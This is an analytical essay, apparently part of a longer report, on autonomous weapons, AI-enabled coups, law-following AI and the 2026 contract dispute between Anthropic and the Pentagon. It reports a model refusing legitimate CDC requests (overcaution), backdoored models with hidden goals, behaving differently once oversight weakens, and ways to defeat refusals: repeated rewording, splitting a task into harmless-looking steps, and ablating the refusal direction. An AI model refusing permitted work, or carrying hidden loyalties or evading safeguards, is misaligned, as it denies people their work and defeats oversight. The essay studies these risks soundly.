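Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since a 2013 mandate, under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed only to start developing rules, and gave experts two years to draft them. The governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances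 autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding text, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Even a strong treaty might not protect crowds from their own government. The convention covers wars between states and, since an amendment in 2001, civil wars, but the amendment expressly excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The chemical weapons treaty forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against rioters. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise forbid machines to choose their targets among enemy soldiers but leave a government free to use such machines on its own citizens.

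Human rights law applies to domestic policing and allows police to kill only when necessary to protect life. It would be hard to show that a machine had made that judgment. But no treaty deals specifically with police robots, and the decisions so far have been local. In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's supervisors voted in late 2022 to let police robots use lethal force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

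On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Britain's plan to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham indicated the international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now the proposal changes nothing for the British police.

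The compact would address the danger of AI systems acting against everyone's wishes, but it is poorly suited to the danger of AI systems obeying one person. A dictator with an obedient drone fleet is a human in control of AI, so he could sign such an agreement in good faith. To protect popular consent, an agreement would also have to settle which humans are in control and who can remove them.

### A ruler who controls the courts

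Legal limits do very little against an existing dictatorship. Laws restrain a government only if someone enforces them, and a ruler who controls the judges and the police can ignore them. After Russia lost the Glukhin case at the European Court of Human Rights, Moscow's cameras kept operating.

Defenders of such laws reply that the laws matter earlier, because they slow the building of the machinery. This is convincing only for some laws. Article 5 and *Carpenter* govern how the authorities may use their tools, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over weapons that the military may go on buying. A government can obey all three while it builds up the equipment, and a later government that captures the courts would inherit that equipment in working order. Tempe's decision to switch off its readers without hiring a replacement is different, because a new government would have to start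 again. The requirement for an act of Congress before the Pentagon creates a new command could also slow the building, provided Hegseth cannot get round it. The Pentagon has allowed a year to bring the command into operation, so a delay of two or three years could push its start past an election.

Laws can also make a breach visible. The federal judge's findings on the troops in Los Angeles gave the public and other courts a detailed account of what the troops had done. Secrecy weakens this effect, because people cannot object to a violation they have not heard of. Crow's Nest noted that in the autumn of 2026 two senators were still pressing the administration over its delay in releasing an opinion by the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. The senators said the opinion detailed serious abuses.

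When a ruler openly breaks the law, the breach matters most to the people ordered to carry it out. In the 2025 survey, a reminder of the law made American troops more willing to refuse to shoot civilians. A clear law gives a hesitant officer a reason to refuse and lets him expect that others will refuse too, even if no judge hears the case. It has no such effect on a drone that fires at whatever its operator's software selects. As machines replace enforcers, fewer people are left who might act on the law without waiting for a court, so a ruler who controls the courts has less to fear from breaking it.

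## Proposals to divide control over automated enforcement

Some researchers hope to restore that check by spreading control of the machines among more people, so that anyone planning to seize power would again have to win many of them over, and by training the machines to refuse certain orders. Governments have adopted very little of this, so the evidence is mostly argument, a few laboratory experiments and a long dispute between one AI company and the Pentagon.

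### Suppliers, commanders and auditors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whose Forethought report warned about machines with singular loyalty, also proposed remedies. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these remedies, and who is best placed to do so varies.

| Remedy | Threat it meets | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | A hidden loyalty or flaw in one supplier's systems | The officials who award contracts |
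| No single person commands enough systems to take power | A president, minister or general who orders a coup | Whoever sets the chain of command, unless a law fixes it |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | An executive or other insider who tampers with a model | The executives who decide what auditors may see |
| Oversight of weapons development by the legislature | A small group that builds an automated force in secret | A compliant majority, or officials who withhold information |
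| Off-switches that work independently of the AI | Machines that join a coup anyway | Whoever holds the switches |

Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent of each other. If three drone makers all use the same AI company's models to write their software, someone inside that company could subvert all three. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several AI companies, as well as several manufacturers, to take part in designing and piloting the weapons.

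One proposal is for junior officers to each control a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only through them. Another is to let a large group of machines act together but require several people to approve its orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

An example with invented figures shows how much requiring several officers' approval might help prevent a coup. Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of agreeing to join one. If one officer can order out the whole force, the plotters have a 10% chance of getting it. If three out of five officers must approve, and each decides independently, the chance falls to about 0.9%. If each officer were out of reach 5% of the time, too few would be available to approve a lawful order about once in 900 attempts. If all five had to approve, this would happen more than one time in five. But if a president picks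 all five for their loyalty, they may all decide alike, and requiring several approvals would then protect the country no better than requiring one.

Another of their suggestions, which they call more speculative, would protect popular consent most directly. A country could forbid fully autonomous weapons to fire on its own citizens and leave any uprising to human soldiers. A president facing a crowd would still not know whether the troops would shoot. But the rule would allow the weapons to attack foreign invaders on home soil, and rulers often describe protesters as foreign agents. The rule would also have to cover police and immigration agencies, which rules for armies tend to miss. It would not cover remotely piloted drones.

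Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty have to find what a skilled person has concealed. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

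This shows that an executive could defeat an audit by restricting access, and it supports the demand by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that auditors see the training data, the code and the model itself. The three regard senior executives as the most dangerous insiders and want security measures that work even against them. Under their proposal, different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that people could check that nobody had altered the model. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had inserted into the model before the company took the fingerprint.

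Legislators could watch for a secret build-up of weapons if companies and officials told them enough. The report recommends telling members of all the major parties what the most advanced models can do and who is using them. It also recommends watching factories that make ordinary drones but could quickly switch to making weapons.

These proposals are for democracies, since a dictator has no reason to adopt them. In a democracy, the safeguards might help even against a leader with the power to remove them, because removing them would take time and effort, and some leaders would consider seizing power only if it looked easy. Laws are harder to remove than company policies but also harder to pass, so company policies will probably come first.

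### Machines that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people who direct them only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm the person they serve, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid police attention.

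In one of its invented scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused the order or told a journalist.

O'Keefe and co-authors think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. They suggest that an agency should have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the agent should obey the law even when its users tell it not to. They do not expect perfect compliance with every regulation. They care most about core constitutional and criminal law, and would sometimes let an agent take an action that might turn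 out to be illegal.

Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Language models can read the statutes directly. In one set of tests, GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules correctly in 82% of cases but recalled them correctly in only 59%. Models have improved greatly since then and can look up the text, so knowledge of the law is probably no longer the main obstacle.

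It is less clear that developers can make an AI system's obedience to the law last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that legal systems already contain entities that can bear duties without being full legal persons, but is more doubtful about the technical side, since a system might behave lawfully during testing and stop once oversight weakens.

Sometimes it is unclear what the law requires. Suppose two candidates each claim to have won an election, and both send orders to the army's drones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider three ways a system might decide whose orders to follow, and find problems with all of them. It could work out what the people who wrote its rules intended, but this would give them too much power, since they may have had intentions that nobody else knew about. It could predict how a court would rule, but judges whom every drone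 obeyed could stage a coup themselves, whereas soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the country. Or it could interpret the text itself, in which case someone may find a loophole. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing systems in advance on an enormous number of strange cases. This should reduce the number of surprises, but it cannot determine who won a disputed election.

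A ruler who controls the legislature can make his orders legal. Hungary's law allowing face recognition at banned Pride marches conflicted with EU law, so a law-following system in Budapest would have had to follow one and break the other. In the United States, a law-following drone would probably treat the president's orders as lawful once he had invoked the Insurrection Act.

Courts have sometimes expected people to refuse orders that local law allowed. After German reunification, judges convicted border guards who had shot people trying to escape across the Berlin Wall, and rejected the defence that East German law had permitted the shootings. A machine that interpreted the law as East German officials did, and followed it, would have fired. Developers could give machines a rule against atrocities that applied regardless of the law, but someone would have to write that rule and decide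 what counted as an atrocity.

### My Lai and the drone overhead

Human soldiers are an unreliable check. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, mostly old men, women and children. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, recall how Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers. At one point he told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or on the people he was rescuing. Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone could one day intervene as Thompson did.

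Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that intervenes against soldiers who are shooting, rather than one that refuses an order to shoot. If it only sent pictures, it would be a tool. If it warned the soldiers that they were attacking civilians, it would be more like a coach, whom they could ignore, though less easily if it also reported them to headquarters. If it threatened to fire on them, it would be an enforcer. Probasco and Jang wrote in 2025 that such a drone was not yet possible, and they do not advocate giving AI more authority.

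A machine might well have behaved better than the men at My Lai. Their company had suffered dozens of casualties in the campaign, and a machine would not seek revenge for dead friends or fear a court martial. Engineers can also test a machine on thousands of simulated massacres before deploying it, which an army cannot do with its soldiers. The human standard is not very high, since no more than half of the American troops in the 2025 survey said they would refuse specific orders to commit atrocities.

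However, Thompson acted against a superior officer on his own judgment, which headquarters had no way to adjust beforehand. A commander who dislikes a machine's refusals can have engineers retrain it or replace it with one that refuses less often, without having to arrest anyone. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so if one drone mistakes a group of villagers for fighters, the others probably will too.

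A commander can also repeat a request that a machine has refused. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful request 95% of the time, and the commander rewords the request after each refusal. If the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that the model will comply at least once within 20 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. A human soldier would remember the earlier requests and might report them. A system could log every attempt and lock after the first refusal, but this would help only if the commander could not reset it and someone else read the log.

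A ruler could also use the same drone against his own troops, because a drone that can report a unit for shooting civilians can also report one for not shooting them. Probasco and Jang see signs that senior leaders in Russia and China might rely on technical systems to avoid depending on junior soldiers. Colonel Balbas could not have stalled for long in Manila if such a drone had been above him.

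Machines could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do, if their designers want them to and the people who might give such orders cannot change the machines. Engineers may be able to build machines that refuse, but whether those people can change them depends on who controls the engineers.

### Published rules and tests of refusal

AI companies already write rules about power for their models. In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to others, and is acting openly.

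This goes beyond following the law, so it could still apply after a ruler rewrote the law. But it leaves more to the judgment of the model and the company that trains it. Anthropic also says the guidance does not fully fit some of its specialised models. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, stated in 2025 that people should never use its models for "persecution or mass surveillance".

There is little published evidence on whether models follow such rules when officials ask for help with repression. O'Keefe and co-authors report that developers track how often their models refuse forbidden requests and how often they wrongly refuse permitted ones, but that it is unclear how well the models obey the law. A model that refuses crude requests might still help with repression, because an official can divide the work into harmless-looking tasks. He could ask the model to translate some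 messages, then rank accounts by influence, then match names to addresses. If he makes each request in a separate session, the model has little reason to refuse any of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend reviewing how people use a model over many sessions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a real case of a model refusing a government agency. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to enable the agency's work. The episode, which had nothing to do with repression, shows only that models sometimes refuse legitimate requests and that a company can change this when a government customer complains.

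Anyone with a copy of a model may be able to remove its refusals. In 2024, researchers studied 13 openly available chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they erased that direction, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. A government that ran its own copy of an open model could do the same without consulting the company that trained it.

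### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government fought Anthropic over limits the company had written into its contracts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

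Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can build a picture of anyone's life from data that agencies buy without a warrant. He also said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets by themselves, and that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops.

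These limits did not amount to a general defence of popular consent. Amodei supported lawful surveillance of foreigners and thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. Much of his objection to the weapons would disappear if the models became reliable enough, but reliable weapons would also be more useful to a ruler who wanted to do without soldiers.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

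Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Justice Department later described a narrower ban, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

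The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government is responsible for defence and cannot plan operations around a supplier that might object to them. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, DW reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that a hostile supplier might disable or alter a model during a war.

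Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed partly about definitions, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested. Anthropic complained that legal wording in the last contract draft would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

Elon Musk's rival company xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses", and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the published weapons clause applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, including Directive 3000.09. OpenAI pointed to other safeguards, such as running its models on its own cloud systems and involving its own security-cleared staff. In a memo to his employees, Amodei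 dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation in late March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

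In the second case, by contrast, the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

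The majority's deference is understandable, since judges know little about how an army should manage unpredictable software. But rival models are unpredictable too, and in the San Francisco case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left distrust of the company as its only reason for treating Anthropic differently.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had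 apparently not decided by early December. Anthropic had by then defeated one designation, but the other still excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Executives in place of soldiers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. This objection is hard to answer when applied to machines that refuse orders. Thousands of soldiers each hold a small part of the veto when they can refuse, but if a company trains the refusals, a few unelected executives can decide for every machine at once. The skills they need to train a machine to refuse orders would also help them give it a hidden loyalty.

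A company is also easier to punish than an army. Trump started removing Claude from every federal agency with a single social media post, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Executives who have to consider shareholders and staff may give in sooner than an officer who puts only himself at risk.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had much less veto power than Hegseth suggested. The district court found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, enforce the limits technically, or alter or switch off a model after delivery. It could refuse to sign a contract or supply the next model, but it could not stop an operation. Refusals trained into the model would be a stronger check, because they would still work after delivery.

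Defenders of such refusals can reply that the power to refuse is less dangerous than the power to command, because a company that can only stop a drone cannot use it to arrest anyone. This argument holds if the drone refuses everyone's unlawful orders alike. But an executive who could make it refuse one party's orders and obey the other's would have considerable political power, even if he never gave it an order himself.

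Public rules would make such favouritism easier to detect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to share the full rules for high-stakes military models with several independent bodies, and to publish a version with secret details removed. Outside auditors could then check whether the models followed the rules. But the experiment with four teams suggests that auditors might miss a hidden exception if they can use a model only as customers do.

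The same report proposes sharing control within companies and between companies and governments. Strong independent boards would supervise executives, and employees would keep some influence even after AI could do their jobs. Employees do not always side with their company's commercial interests. For example, a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. But employees have influence only while a company needs them, so automating AI research would weaken this check, just as automating the army weakens the check that soldiers provide.

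Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought contracts were a particularly promising way to share power, and wanted both sides to be able to veto especially dangerous uses. But a contract gives little protection when the customer can penalise a supplier for insisting on the terms. Less than a year after this advice was published, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up its two limits and punished it for refusing.

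Using several suppliers, as they advise, also makes it easier for a government to get round a company that refuses. Someone planning a coup through hidden loyalties might have to corrupt several companies, but a government that wants help with surveillance needs only one to agree. If each of four suppliers independently had an even chance of refusing, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would agree. Hegseth made a similar point when he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

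Legislators could solve this by setting the same limits for every supplier. If Congress had banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, "all lawful uses" would not have covered it, and Amodei would not have had to set his company's limit himself. An elected body would also have made the rule, which answers much of Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. But a later Congress that supported a repressive president could repeal the ban. The remaining check would then be suppliers, their staff and the people still operating the machines, if they were willing to refuse.
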